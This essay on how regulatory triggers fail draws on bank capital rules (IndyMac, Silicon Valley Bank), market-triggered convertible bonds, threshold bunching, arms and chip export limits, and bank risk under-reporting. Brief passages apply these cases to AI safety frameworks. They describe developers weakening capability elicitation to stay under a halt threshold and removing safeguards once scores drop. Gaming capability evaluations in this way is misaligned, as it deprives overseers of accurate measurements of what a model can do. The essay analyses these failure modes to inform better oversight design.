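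### Warnings without consequences

Supervisors already had many of these warnings. Of 252 banks that failed between January 2008 and September 2010, 82.5% had appeared on a regulator's watch list in the two years before failure. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

Regulators acted much later. GAO reviewed 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 and found that half had faced no enforcement action outside PCA until the last 180 days before they failed. For 28% of them, the first action came in the last 90 days. Regulators then improved, and these shares fell to about 22% and 8% among the later failures GAO reviewed.

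GAO counted how many failed banks had been on the watch lists, but not how many listed banks survived, so its count does not establish that a listing should have triggered mandatory action. The Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve looked at a stricter category, "problem banks", which examiners had given one of the two worst ratings. Between January 2006 and March 2010, 679 problem banks, 61% of the total, never became undercapitalised. Some may have recovered because regulators stepped in, and others may have got worse later. Still, a rule that imposed severe restrictions on every problem bank would have applied them to many that did not need them.

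The remedy is to reserve severe consequences for more reliable warnings. Putting a bank on a watch list could require it to stop growing quickly or accept another examination, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Closing it should require stronger evidence. AI developers could likewise respond to an early, uncertain sign of a dangerous ability with more testing and security work, and halt only at a later threshold.

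### IndyMac's $18 million

IndyMac, a California savings bank, had a slow measure and a supervisor willing to adjust it. The US Treasury's internal auditor, its Office of Inspector General (OIG), investigated the bank's failure in *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009). It found that IndyMac grew from nearly $5 billion of assets in 2000 to over $30 billion in early 2008, often lending without checking borrowers' incomes. The bank made its money by selling the loans, and when the market for them collapsed in 2007, it had to keep $10.7 billion of loans that it could not sell.

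IndyMac's managers had seen signs of a coming fall in property values as early as 2004, yet the bank's allowance for losses shrank as a share of its loans until 2007. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), sometimes assigned as many as 40 examiners to the bank. OTS treated growth and profits as evidence of good management. It rated the bank satisfactory until January 2008 and took no enforcement action until June of that year.

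In spring 2008 IndyMac's auditor proposed corrections that would have put its total capital ratio for 31 March below 10%, the minimum for a well-capitalised bank. Treasury OIG's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) describes how the bank avoided this. On 9 May its chief executive asked an OTS regional director whether IndyMac could record new money from its parent company as if it had arrived by 31 March. The director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to stay above 10%. Without that money, the ratio would have been 9.98%, according to American Banker's *OTS Official Suspended for IndyMac Backdating*.

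If IndyMac had dropped a category, it would have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking brokered deposits, which middlemen collect from savers around the country. It held $6.9 billion of these at the end of March. OTS finally moved it down a category on 1 July, after customers had begun a run on the bank, and closed it on 11 July. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion.

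The director of OTS called the backdating a relatively small factor in the failure and pointed out that IndyMac's brokered deposits had been falling anyway. ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* put the cost of the resulting delay at tens of millions of dollars. Both can be true, because tens of millions is under 1% of the total loss. IndyMac failed because of bad loans, and by May 2008 it was too late for reporting the correct capital ratio to prevent most of the damage.

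The same quarter's accounts contained a better warning. IndyMac reported a ratio of 10.26% but disclosed that rating agencies had downgraded many of its mortgage securities in April, after the quarter ended. Applying the new ratings would have cut the ratio to 9.27%. Treasury OIG concluded that OTS could have used this disclosure to move the bank down a category in May. OTS did not act on the downgrades, even though it let the bank count money that also arrived after the quarter ended.

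Besides IndyMac, OTS identified five other savings banks that had backdated capital, and Treasury OIG found that a senior OTS official had ordered one of them to do it. OTS made only one of the five reverse the entry. A trigger's rules should therefore fix the measurement date and specify which later events count, treating good and bad news alike.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Unlike IndyMac's capital, Silicon Valley Bank's did not come close to a threshold before the bank failed. At the end of 2022, its parent company reported a CET1 ratio of 12%, above the average for banks of similar size and nearly twice the 6.5% that PCA requires of a well-capitalised bank. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023, citing inadequate liquidity (too little ready cash to pay depositors) and insolvency.

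The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, those bonds lost value, but most of the loss did not reduce its regulatory capital unless it sold them. Much of its funding came from deposits above the insurance limit, whose owners had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. When they did, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss. Signature Bank, which failed two days later, had also been well capitalised under PCA shortly before its failure.

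Other measures had looked bad for years. GAO found that Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% for similar banks. Federal Reserve examiners raised concerns about its liquidity and risk management from 2018, and in 2021 they reported "foundational shortcomings" in its planning for a loss of funding. They started work on an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

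The Federal Reserve instructed examiners in its guidance to consider how many concerns at a bank were unresolved, but set no number at which they had to escalate. Officials defended this as leaving room for judgment. GAO argued in November 2024 that the lack of enforceable standards on governance and risk management may also have contributed to the delay in escalating.

A liquidity trigger might have worked better, though much would have depended on the length of time it covered. In 2020 examiners found that the bank's own stress tests showed ample liquidity. But those tests gave no insight into periods of 30 days or less, and depositors emptied the bank within days.

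### What PCA did achieve

PCA reduced the forbearance that GAO had criticised in 1991. The Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve found that regulators generally applied PCA as the law required and closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. In their view, it limited leniency and helped stop desperate banks from taking large risks to rebuild their capital, which the closure models predict such banks will do.

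Regulators told GAO in 2011 that PCA had other benefits. It gave state officials the backing to close a bank despite heavy pressure to keep it open. The 90-day deadline let possible buyers inspect a failing bank in advance, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids. Banks also held more capital than they otherwise would, to stay well clear of the thresholds. These are the views of people who run the system, but a study of failed banks would probably miss the last benefit.

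PCA also has drawbacks. Investors may avoid a troubled bank if they expect its closure to wipe them out, which makes recovery harder. An industry group complained that PCA forces banks to preserve capital in a downturn, when they most need to draw on it.

### Proposals for a better measure

In a survey for the 2011 study, 23 of 29 regulators, researchers and industry representatives wanted to change PCA. Their three favourite options were to adjust the capital thresholds for each bank's risks, raise all the thresholds, and add a trigger based on something other than capital.

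Raising the thresholds makes even a slow measure trigger sooner. As a group, the failing banks in GAO's data fell below a leverage ratio of 8% in the third quarter of 2008, at least nine months before they would have fallen below 4%. But a higher threshold also catches more healthy banks, and it may lead banks to lend less or to seek riskier investments. Regulators have since raised some of the thresholds, including the Tier 1 ratio for a well-capitalised bank, which was 6% in 2011 and is now 8%. Higher thresholds could not have given warning at Silicon Valley Bank, because its capital ratio left out most of the losses.

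Another option is a nonperforming-asset coverage ratio, which corrects capital for bad loans that the bank has not yet written down. It adds the loan-loss allowance to equity, subtracts some fraction of nonperforming loans and divides by assets. Subtracting half of nonperforming loans from equity would have lowered the ratio for GAO's failing banks from 4.9% in the third quarter of 2008 to 2.6% in the fourth, while their ordinary leverage ratio was still 6.35%. Including the allowance, which this calculation omits, would have delayed the fall somewhat. The corrected ratio is harder to inflate because a missed payment is easier to verify than a forecast of losses, although a bank can still disguise a bad loan by lending the borrower more money to make the payments. The ratio would also have missed the losses at Silicon Valley Bank, which were on bonds.

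Triggers based on other measures have the most support from auditors and the most resistance from regulators. In GAO's survey, 26 of 28 respondents thought that one based on asset quality would make PCA more effective. The objections are serious:

- Some weaknesses are hard to express as a number. Regulators said this about bank management in 1991, and in the 1990s they tried and failed to develop a reliable measure of loan concentration.
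- The next crisis may have different causes. FDIC officials made this point after 2023, when two banks failed from runs and poor risk management rather than the property loans that had sunk so many in 2008.
- The public may see a trigger tied to a type of lending as a government restriction on that lending.

GAO's concentration index partly addresses the second objection, because it rises when a bank concentrates on any sector. Using several measures would also help. In 1991 GAO proposed letting regulators waive a required step if they justified and documented the decision. This would reduce the harm from false alarms but bring back some of the discretion that had caused the problem.

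In March 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers based on measures other than capital. Congress had not acted as of February 2026, according to GAO's records. GAO had also asked the Federal Reserve to give examiners measurable criteria for escalating their concerns. The Federal Reserve trained staff to write clearer criticisms in 2025, but in August 2026 its staff said they were still evaluating the procedures. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also required the Federal Reserve to write a rule on early intervention at large institutions. The Federal Reserve proposed one in 2012 but never finished it.

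The FDIC has tried measuring how long a problem has gone uncorrected, which doesn't require predicting the cause of the next crisis. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider enforcement action when a serious concern is still open at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate it. Liquidity concerns that the FDIC raised at Signature Bank in 2018 were still open when the bank failed in 2023. GAO calculated that the new procedure would have required examiners to consider escalation as early as 2019, but would not have required them to escalate. The FDIC said it planned to make escalation the expected response.

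A safety framework for AI could use the same measure and state what happens if a developer has not fixed a serious weakness within a set time after testers report it. The age of a finding is easy to check and hard to dispute. The trigger would still depend on testers recording the finding, and they might hesitate if they knew the consequence.

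## Convertible bonds and triggers that disturb their own measure

A bank's reported capital falls late, but its share price falls as soon as investors expect losses. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2015), in *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles with Stock Price Triggers*, cite a comparison by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England of large banks before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The banks that later failed or needed public help had almost the same regulatory capital ratios as the others, and shortly before the collapse their average ratio was higher. But the market value of their equity had dropped far below that of the others well before then.

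Economists therefore proposed that a CoCo should convert into shares when the bank's share price falls to a set level. Banks had issued more than $360 billion of CoCos by 2015, but every CoCo issued up to 2018 had a trigger based on accounting capital, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018). Policymakers distrusted price triggers partly because conversion changes what a share is worth. Investors must guess whether the bond will convert in order to price the shares, so the share price that triggers conversion itself depends on whether they expect conversion.

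### Two prices or none

Sundaresan and Wang (2010) recognised in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* that a market trigger could avoid the weaknesses of accounting ratios and regulators' discretion. The share price is the natural price to watch, because shareholders take losses before CoCo holders do. The price of a safer claim, such as the bank's ordinary bonds, might hardly fall as the bank weakened, since investors would expect the CoCo to absorb the losses.

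A small example shows the difficulty. A bank has assets of 110, deposits of 90, a CoCo of 10 and 10 shares, and the CoCo is due for repayment today. If the CoCo does not convert, shareholders own 110 − 90 − 10 = 10, or 1.00 per share. If it converts, the bank owes only the deposits, and the old and new shareholders divide 20 between them. The share price then depends on how many new shares the CoCo holders receive.

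| New shares | Trigger price | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Which outcome is consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Both |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.33 | Neither |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The price is 1.00 either way |

With 20 new shares, investors who expect no conversion pay 1.00, which is above the trigger, so the CoCo does not convert. Investors who expect conversion pay 0.67, which is below the trigger, so it converts. Either belief proves correct, and the bank's assets do not determine which one investors will hold.

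With 5 new shares, whatever investors expect turns out to be wrong. If they expect no conversion, they pay 1.00, and that price triggers conversion. If they expect conversion, they pay 1.33, and that price prevents it.

To see when this happens, let A be the bank's assets, D its deposits, C the CoCo, n the existing shares, m the new shares and p the trigger price. The two outcomes are consistent under these conditions:

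No conversion: A > D + np + C

Conversion: A ≤ D + np + mp

The conditions cover every asset value exactly once only if mp = C. The new shares, valued at the trigger price, must be worth as much as the debt they replace, so that conversion at that price transfers no value between shareholders and CoCo holders. Twenty shares at 0.80 are worth 16, more than the debt, and two prices are possible when assets are above 108 and no higher than 114. Five shares at 1.10 are worth 5.50, less than the debt, and no price is consistent when assets are above 106.5 and no higher than 111. With ten new shares, the price is 1.00 when assets are 110, whatever the trigger, but only a trigger of 1.00 gives exactly one price at every asset value.

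The rule is harder to satisfy before the repayment date, because the CoCo's value changes. Sundaresan and Wang gave an example with one existing share, senior bonds of 90, a CoCo of 10, two new shares and a trigger price of 5. This satisfies the rule on the final day, since two shares at 5 are worth 10. But suppose the bank's assets are worth 100 today and will end at 80, 100 or 120, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The CoCo may not be repaid in full, so today it is worth only 5.83. Converting it now would give its holders shares worth 8.33. The share price could be 6.67 without conversion or 4.17 with it, on opposite sides of the trigger. To prevent this, the contract would have to grant about 1.17 new shares today and a different number on other days, and nobody could calculate those numbers when drafting it.

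Two possible prices also give both sides a reason to manipulate the market. In the 20-share example, conversion would raise the CoCo holders' claim from 10 to 13.33 at the shareholders' expense. CoCo holders could borrow shares and sell them to push the price down to the trigger, then use the new shares they received from conversion to replace the borrowed ones. Shareholders would want to keep the price above the trigger.

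Sundaresan and Wang pointed to a similar contest in 1994–95 over options that paid out if the price of Venezuelan government bonds rose to a set level. The fund that owned the options bought bonds to push the price up, while the investment bank that had sold the options tried to keep it down. At the height of the contest, about 20% of the outstanding bonds changed hands and the price rose by 10%.

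Many supporters of CoCos wanted conversion to hurt shareholders, so that banks would take fewer risks. The published version of the paper, *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015), concluded that the no-transfer rule made such a penalty impossible.

### The error in Theorem 1

That conclusion was too strong. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in the proof of Theorem 1, which required the CoCo to be worth exactly what it would convert into at every date when it might convert. The proof treated the values of the CoCo and the bank's assets as if they could move independently. Because the CoCo's value depends on the assets, it must equal the value of the shares only at the moment of conversion. Before then, the CoCo can be worth less than the shares it will become, so conversion can penalise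 shareholders.

The reason is that investors can see conversion coming. Suppose that the CoCo in the 20-share example has no repayment date, that the bank's assets change value gradually and that investors trade continuously. If investors expected conversion only once assets fell to 108, the share price would be 0.80 just before conversion and 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 just after. They would sell earlier to avoid this drop, so the price would reach 0.80 while assets were still above 108. The same argument rules out every level below 114. At 114, a share is worth 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80 after conversion, so the price doesn't drop and the CoCo converts there.

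Glasserman and Nouri (2016), in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, independently reached the same result for a more general class of cases. They found that several prices are possible if trading happens at separate dates, but that continuous trading largely rules this out because the price adjusts as it approaches the trigger. Their main condition is that the consequence must match the direction of the crossing, so if a falling share price triggers conversion, conversion should be bad for shareholders. A high enough trigger price ensures this. If 20 new shares replace a debt of 10, any trigger price above 0.50 is high enough.

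Terms that favour shareholders, where the new shares are worth less than the principal, cause more trouble. Pennacchi and Tchistyi showed in their 2015 paper that a CoCo with such terms and a repayment date has no consistent share price, because the lump sum due at the end recreates the contradiction in the 5-share example. A CoCo that never matures usually avoids this problem, and AT1 bonds must be of this type. In one of their examples, there is no consistent price only if the volatility of the bank's assets (the typical size of yearly changes in their value) is below 0.47%. They put the volatility for three large US banks at about 4%. The limit would rise to 3.4% if the bank's cash flows grew much faster, but they considered that assumption highly unrealistic.

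These results all depend on gradual change. News about a bank often arrives suddenly, and a contract might check only the closing price each day, which allows for the multiple prices that Glasserman and Nouri found with separate trading dates. Uncertainty about the bank's assets can sometimes help. In the model in *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information*, each investor has a private estimate of those assets, and there is only one equilibrium. Adding a public signal narrows the range of designs that have a single equilibrium.

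### Laboratory markets

Since no bank had issued a CoCo with a price trigger, Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) tested the idea in laboratory markets in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*. They ran 34 sessions with 424 students at Virginia Commonwealth University. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to buy and sell an asset that stood for a bank's shares. Its true value was drawn at random between $2 and $8 in laboratory money, with each laboratory dollar worth a twelfth of a real one. Six traders valued the asset at that amount and four at 60 cents less, which gave them a reason to trade. Traders knew their own valuation but not which group they belonged to.

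Conversion was the right decision if the true value was below $5. Under the fixed trigger, conversion happened automatically when the median price was below $5. In other sessions, three students acted as regulators, who saw the median price but not the true value. They earned $10 in laboratory money for a correct decision, and the computer carried out one regulator's decision, chosen at random. Conversion raised or lowered the asset's value by $2, depending on the session.

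The table gives the error rates for true values within 60 cents of the $5 line, where most errors occurred.

| Effect of conversion | True value | Right decision | Errors, fixed trigger | Errors, regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $2 | $4.40–$4.99 | Convert | 58% | 34% |
| Adds $2 | $5.00–$5.59 | Do not convert | About 8% | 50% |
| Removes $2 | $5.00–$5.59 | Do not convert | 67% | 45% |

Under the fixed trigger, errors occurred where the theory predicted. When conversion added value, traders who expected it bid the price above $5, which prevented the conversion and caused missed crossings. When conversion removed value, traders who feared it pushed the price below $5, which triggered the conversion and caused false alarms. In rounds without conversion, prices had differed from the true value by only 14 to 28 cents on average. The average gap was $1.41 wider when a value-adding conversion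 was due and the true value was just below $5.

When conversion added value, a price of $5.50 could mean that the asset was worth $5.50, or that it was worth $3.50 and traders expected conversion to add $2. Regulators therefore made mistakes on both sides of the line and over a wider range of values. Davis and colleagues also let traders buy and sell tickets that paid $1 if the regulator converted, so that the ticket price would show what traders expected. This made asset prices more accurate, but just above $5, where regulators most needed help, the average ticket price was 52 or 62 cents, which implied close to even odds of conversion.

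Davis and Prescott (2017) ran a second experiment, with 18 sessions and 234 students, to test whether regulators could do better than a fixed trigger. Regulators made fewer errors than the trigger when conversion hurt shareholders, and more when it helped them. Giving regulators extra information sometimes made the results worse. When each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the true value, traders tended to behave as if regulators always knew it, so regulators who did not know it drew the wrong conclusions from prices. When regulators could pay to wait for better information, they waited too often.

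The fixed trigger's errors were mostly on one side of $5 and switched sides when the effect of conversion was reversed, which suggests that feedback caused most of them. Some of the errors near $5 probably have a simpler cause, which is that a trader whose own valuation was $4.80 could not tell whether the true value was $4.80 or $5.40. But that uncertainty existed on both sides of $5, so it does not explain why the errors were mostly on one side.

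The markets were also simpler than real ones. Each round settled at a single median price, which is closer to trading at separate dates than to continuous trading. Nobody held a CoCo, so no trader could profit by forcing a conversion. The regulators also faced no political pressure.

### Changing what the trigger watches

In the worked example, conversion changes how the shareholders and CoCo holders divide 20 between them, but the total stays the same. A trigger based on the combined value of the shares and the CoCo would therefore avoid the feedback. McDonald (2011), in *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger*, credited this idea to the economist George Pennacchi and noted that it requires an observable market price for every claim whose value changes on conversion. Davis and colleagues had a more basic objection. A CoCo is meant to make a weak bank healthier by reducing its debt.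 If it does, conversion also raises the total, and some feedback remains.

McDonald's proposal adds a second condition. In his example, the bank's share price and an index of financial companies' shares both start at 100. A $1,000 bond converts into 20 shares if the bank's share price is below $50 and the index is below 90. In a general crisis, the bond converts and supports the bank. If only the bank is in trouble, the bond remains a debt and the bank can go bankrupt, so shareholders and managers still have reason to fear failure. Pushing down the bank's share price doesn't trigger conversion while the index is at 90 or above, and a broad index is hard for any trader to move.

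Once the index is below 90, however, the share price alone determines whether the bond converts, and the feedback returns. McDonald accepted Sundaresan and Wang's requirement that the new shares be worth the bond's face value at the trigger, as 20 shares at $50 are for a $1,000 bond. But bondholders can still gain by manipulating the price. If the share price is $51, a bondholder who briefly pushes it to $49 gets 20 shares, which are worth $1,020 when the price recovers.

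Giving bondholders only 19 shares would make this unprofitable unless the true price was above $52.63. But 19 shares at $50 are worth $950, so conversion would favour shareholders. Under Pennacchi and Tchistyi's later result, a bond on those terms with a repayment date, like McDonald's five-year bond, has no consistent share price if the trigger depends only on the bank's own share price.

The second condition also has to be independent of the first. If one bank is so large that its failure would push the index below 90, and conversion would prevent that failure, the contradiction reappears. Investors who expect conversion keep the index above 90, which prevents conversion, while investors who expect no conversion push it below 90, which causes conversion.

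McDonald's design also assumes that markets stay open and that share prices fall when a bank is in danger. If investors hoped for a government rescue that spared shareholders, prices could stay up and the bonds could fail to convert when needed. He thought this failure much worse than an unnecessary conversion, after which a healthy bank could buy back the new shares.

### A consequence that shareholders do not resist

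Melin and Panjwani (2024), in *Optimal Design of Contingent Capital*, instead changed what happens when the trigger fires. Their contract sets the CoCo holders' stake so that shareholders are indifferent between converting and carrying on as before. Shareholders then have no reason to manipulate the measure or renegotiate the contract.

A regulator first chooses the capital ratio at which the CoCo will convert. For each ratio, there is exactly one fraction of the bank, δ, that the CoCo holders should receive. Ignoring taxes, conversion then happens when the bank's assets fall to

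A* = [γ ÷ (γ + 1)] × (D + C/δ)

Here D and C are what the interest payments on the bank's ordinary debt and on the CoCo would be worth if they continued forever. γ depends on the interest rate and on the growth and volatility of the bank's assets, and is smaller when the assets are more volatile. Melin and Panjwani's baseline figures are an interest rate of 6%, growth of 1% and volatility of 10%, which make γ equal to 4.

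Suppose D is 90 and C is 10, and the CoCo holders receive 5 new shares alongside 10 existing ones, so δ is one third. Conversion should then happen when assets are 0.8 × (90 + 30) = 96. In the model, the existing shares are then worth 7.80 and the new ones 3.90. The total of 11.70 exceeds 96 − 90 = 6 because shareholders gain if the bank recovers and can walk away if it does not. The matching trigger is a capital ratio of 7.80 ÷ 96, or about 8.1%.

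The benefit of this design is that small changes in the timing of conversion matter little. When assets are 100, the prospect of conversion is worth 5.18 to shareholders if the trigger is at 96, 5.07 if it is at 92, and 5.05 if it is at 100. Shareholders would lose slightly by moving the trigger from 96 in either direction, and without taxes the CoCo holders would gain the same small amount. In the 20-share example, by contrast, pushing the price across the trigger was worth 3.33. The CoCo holders lose money at conversion, but they know the terms when they buy the bond and can demand a higher interest rate.

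This also deals with time inconsistency, because shareholders who agreed to the trigger in advance still accept it when it fires. Tax relief complicates matters slightly by lowering the real cost of the coupons for shareholders without benefiting CoCo holders. The CoCo holders then prefer conversion to come a little later, so they have no reason to hasten it.

The same approach works for a CoCo that the bank cancels in return for a partial payment. If the payment is too low, shareholders want to cancel the bond immediately. With the baseline figures and tax relief of 30%, a payment that leaves them indifferent is at most 56% of the bond's face value. A payment of zero leaves them indifferent only if their shares are worthless, and Credit Suisse's shares still had value when its CoCos were cancelled for nothing in 2023.

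The contract relies on several assumptions:

- Neither the CoCo nor the ordinary debt ever matures.
- Asset values change without sudden jumps.
- The capital ratio reflects market values, although the ratio that triggers an AT1 bond comes from the bank's accounts.
- The parties know how risky the bank's assets are and can rely on this not to change.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a bank chooses its own risks. If volatility in the example doubled to 20%, γ would fall to 1.5 and the indifference point would drop from 96 to 72. The 8.1% trigger would still fire at about 80, and shareholders would have a reason to delay it. Melin and Panjwani left empirical tests of the design to future research.

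### Who gains when a trigger fires

Anyone drafting a trigger can apply the same analysis without the mathematics by comparing the positions of each party that can influence the measure just before and just after the threshold. The difference is roughly what that party would be willing to spend to move the measure. For IndyMac, the difference was access to brokered deposits.

Expectations move share prices automatically, but they can affect an AI model's test scores only through the people who produce the scores. A developer that would have to halt after a high score has a reason to put less effort into elicitation, while a commercial partner that would gain new rights from the same score has a reason to push for a generous reading of it. Requiring two measures helps only if no single party can influence both.

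AI rules can also have the same contradiction as the 5-share example. Suppose a rule requires safeguards when a model's score reaches a threshold, and testers measure the model with its safeguards switched on. The safeguards lower the score below the threshold, which ends the obligation. The developer then removes the safeguards, and the score rises again. Testing the model without its safeguards avoids this, just as basing a bank's trigger on the combined value of its shares and CoCo does.

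Making the consequence painless also leaves the developer with little reason to prepare for a halt. A designer who wants deterrence therefore has to accept that the developer will want to influence the measure, and should assign the measurement to someone who neither gains nor loses when the trigger fires.

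## How people behave just short of a threshold

Even with a neutral tester, a developer knows where the threshold is and can plan around it. Suppose a government requires expensive filters at any factory that emits 100 tonnes or more of a pollutant in a year. A factory heading for 104 tonnes can avoid the filters in three ways:

- It can burn less fuel and emit 99 tonnes.
- It can transfer a boiler that emits 5 tonnes to a separate company, so that only 99 tonnes count.
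- It can emit 104 tonnes and report 99.

Burning less fuel is the only response that serves the rule's purpose, because it lowers the pollution as well as the measure. Transferring the boiler is a redesign, which lowers the measure but leaves the pollution unchanged. The false report changes only the number the regulator sees.

### Counting the cases below the line

When many parties respond to a threshold, they leave a visible pattern called bunching, with too many cases just below the line and too few just above it. Economists have used it to study how taxpayers react to tax thresholds. They sort the cases into narrow bands and fit a smooth curve to the bands far from the line. They then extend the curve across the line and compare it with the actual counts. For the factories, the result might look like this:

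| Reported emissions (tonnes) | Factories the curve predicts | Actual factories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–89 | 56 | 57 | +1 |
| 90–94 | 52 | 51 | −1 |
| 95–99 | 48 | 81 | +33 |
| 100–104 | 44 | 21 | −23 |
| 105–109 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| 110–114 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The band just below the line has 33 more factories than expected, and the two bands above the line have 33 fewer in total, so about 33 factories have probably moved below it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a count that averages 48 usually varies by about 7 either way.

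Of the 81 factories in the crowded band, 48 would have been there anyway, so the regulator cannot assume that a particular factory at 97 tonnes did anything unusual. The counts also don't show whether the other 33 burned less fuel, moved a boiler or lied. To find that out, the regulator needs evidence that the factory does not control, such as air samples taken downwind. The method also needs hundreds of cases, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so someone has to examine each AI case individually.

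### Missiles and uranium

Staying just below a threshold can be lawful. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among exporting countries, asks its members to refuse nearly all sales of missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Russia offers foreign buyers a version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. Before India joined the regime in 2016, Russia and India gave their jointly developed BrahMos missile a range of 290 km. In 2017, India tested a version that could fly about 450 km.

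The limit did have an effect, since a missile that flies 290 km threatens fewer places than one that flies 450 km. But the quick extension suggests that the design had spare range. A missile can also fly further with a lighter warhead, so members of the regime are supposed to consider how far it could fly if its owner reduced the payload.

Iran's uranium shows that a short distance on the measure can be misleading. Iran enriched uranium to 60%, which broke the 3.67% cap in the 2015 nuclear agreement and later brought back UN sanctions, but it stayed below the roughly 90% that specialists call weapons grade. The Soufan Center's *UN Sanctions on Iran Are Reimposed* (October 2025) put the stockpile at 400 kg, enough for nine weapons if enriched to 90%.

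By purity, 60% is two thirds of the way to 90%. By effort it is much closer, because most of the work comes at the beginning. The standard formula for the work of enrichment is

Work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the weights of the product, waste and starting material, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Enriching natural uranium to make 1 kg at 90% uranium-235 takes about 193 units of work if the waste contains 0.3%. About 64% of that work is complete when the uranium reaches 3.67%, and about 98% when it reaches 60%.

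A threshold needs a scale on which the distance to it reflects the time or effort left to reach it. AI test scores may not meet this requirement, since a model that scores 60% against a threshold of 90% could be one small improvement away from crossing it.

### Chips built to fit the rule

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to eeNews Europe, the restriction applied to chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and perform at least 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

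Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. Within about a month, Chinese sellers were advertising the A800, a version with its data link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said in Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. An analyst called it a repackaged A100, but considered the slower link a clear drawback in a data centre with thousands of chips. Nvidia later made the H800 by cutting the link speed of its newer H100 by about half, according to DatacenterDynamics, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used it.

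Nvidia had not broken any rules or lied. But the bureau believed such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering whichever figure mattered less to its customers.

In October 2023 the bureau stopped using link speed and adopted two other measures, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A800 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored 1,600 or more with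 a density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily reported that the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. The rule also counted all the chips on one circuit board together.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a lighter licensing requirement began for chips of its density. The H20's memory was also faster than the H100's. Faster memory helps when running a trained model, but the rule did not measure memory speed.

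The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications for China. Since January 2026, it has considered them case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Three other conditions make it harder to redesign a chip to qualify: the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, the exporter must explain any change to its specifications, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

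A chip can also fall just under one of these limits without having been redesigned to do so. The rule gives AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, as an example of a chip that qualifies. The bureau seems to have set the limit to fit products that already existed.

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to cover chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing chips among them. The law firm advised operators with several sites to assess whether to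 separate the computing that serves these customers. Separating it could be careful compliance or the start of another redesign.

Trade figures will be little help in judging how well the January limits work. Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and Beijing had already restricted imports.

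### Banks that understate their risk

Banks estimate much of their own risk, and the lower the estimate, the less capital they need. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compares these estimates with later trading losses. A bank's value-at-risk (VaR) is the daily loss it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If the VaR is accurate, the bank's losses should exceed it about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days, however much risk the bank takes.

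Between 2002 and 2013, losses at the 16 large banks in the study exceeded the banks' value-at-risk (VaR) estimates an average of 0.54 times a quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded VaR 1.17 more times on average in the following quarter. The estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for market conditions in each quarter.

Begley and colleagues tested whether the weaker banks simply had models that failed in the financial crisis by comparing banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR five times in a year enters a "yellow zone", with closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. Banks just inside the zone exceeded their VaR almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just outside it. The quality of a bank's model should not change suddenly at the fifth breach, but its incentives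 do, because the bank already faces much of the penalty for getting caught. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, since breaches cluster in turbulent periods and a bank with five recent breaches may still be in one.

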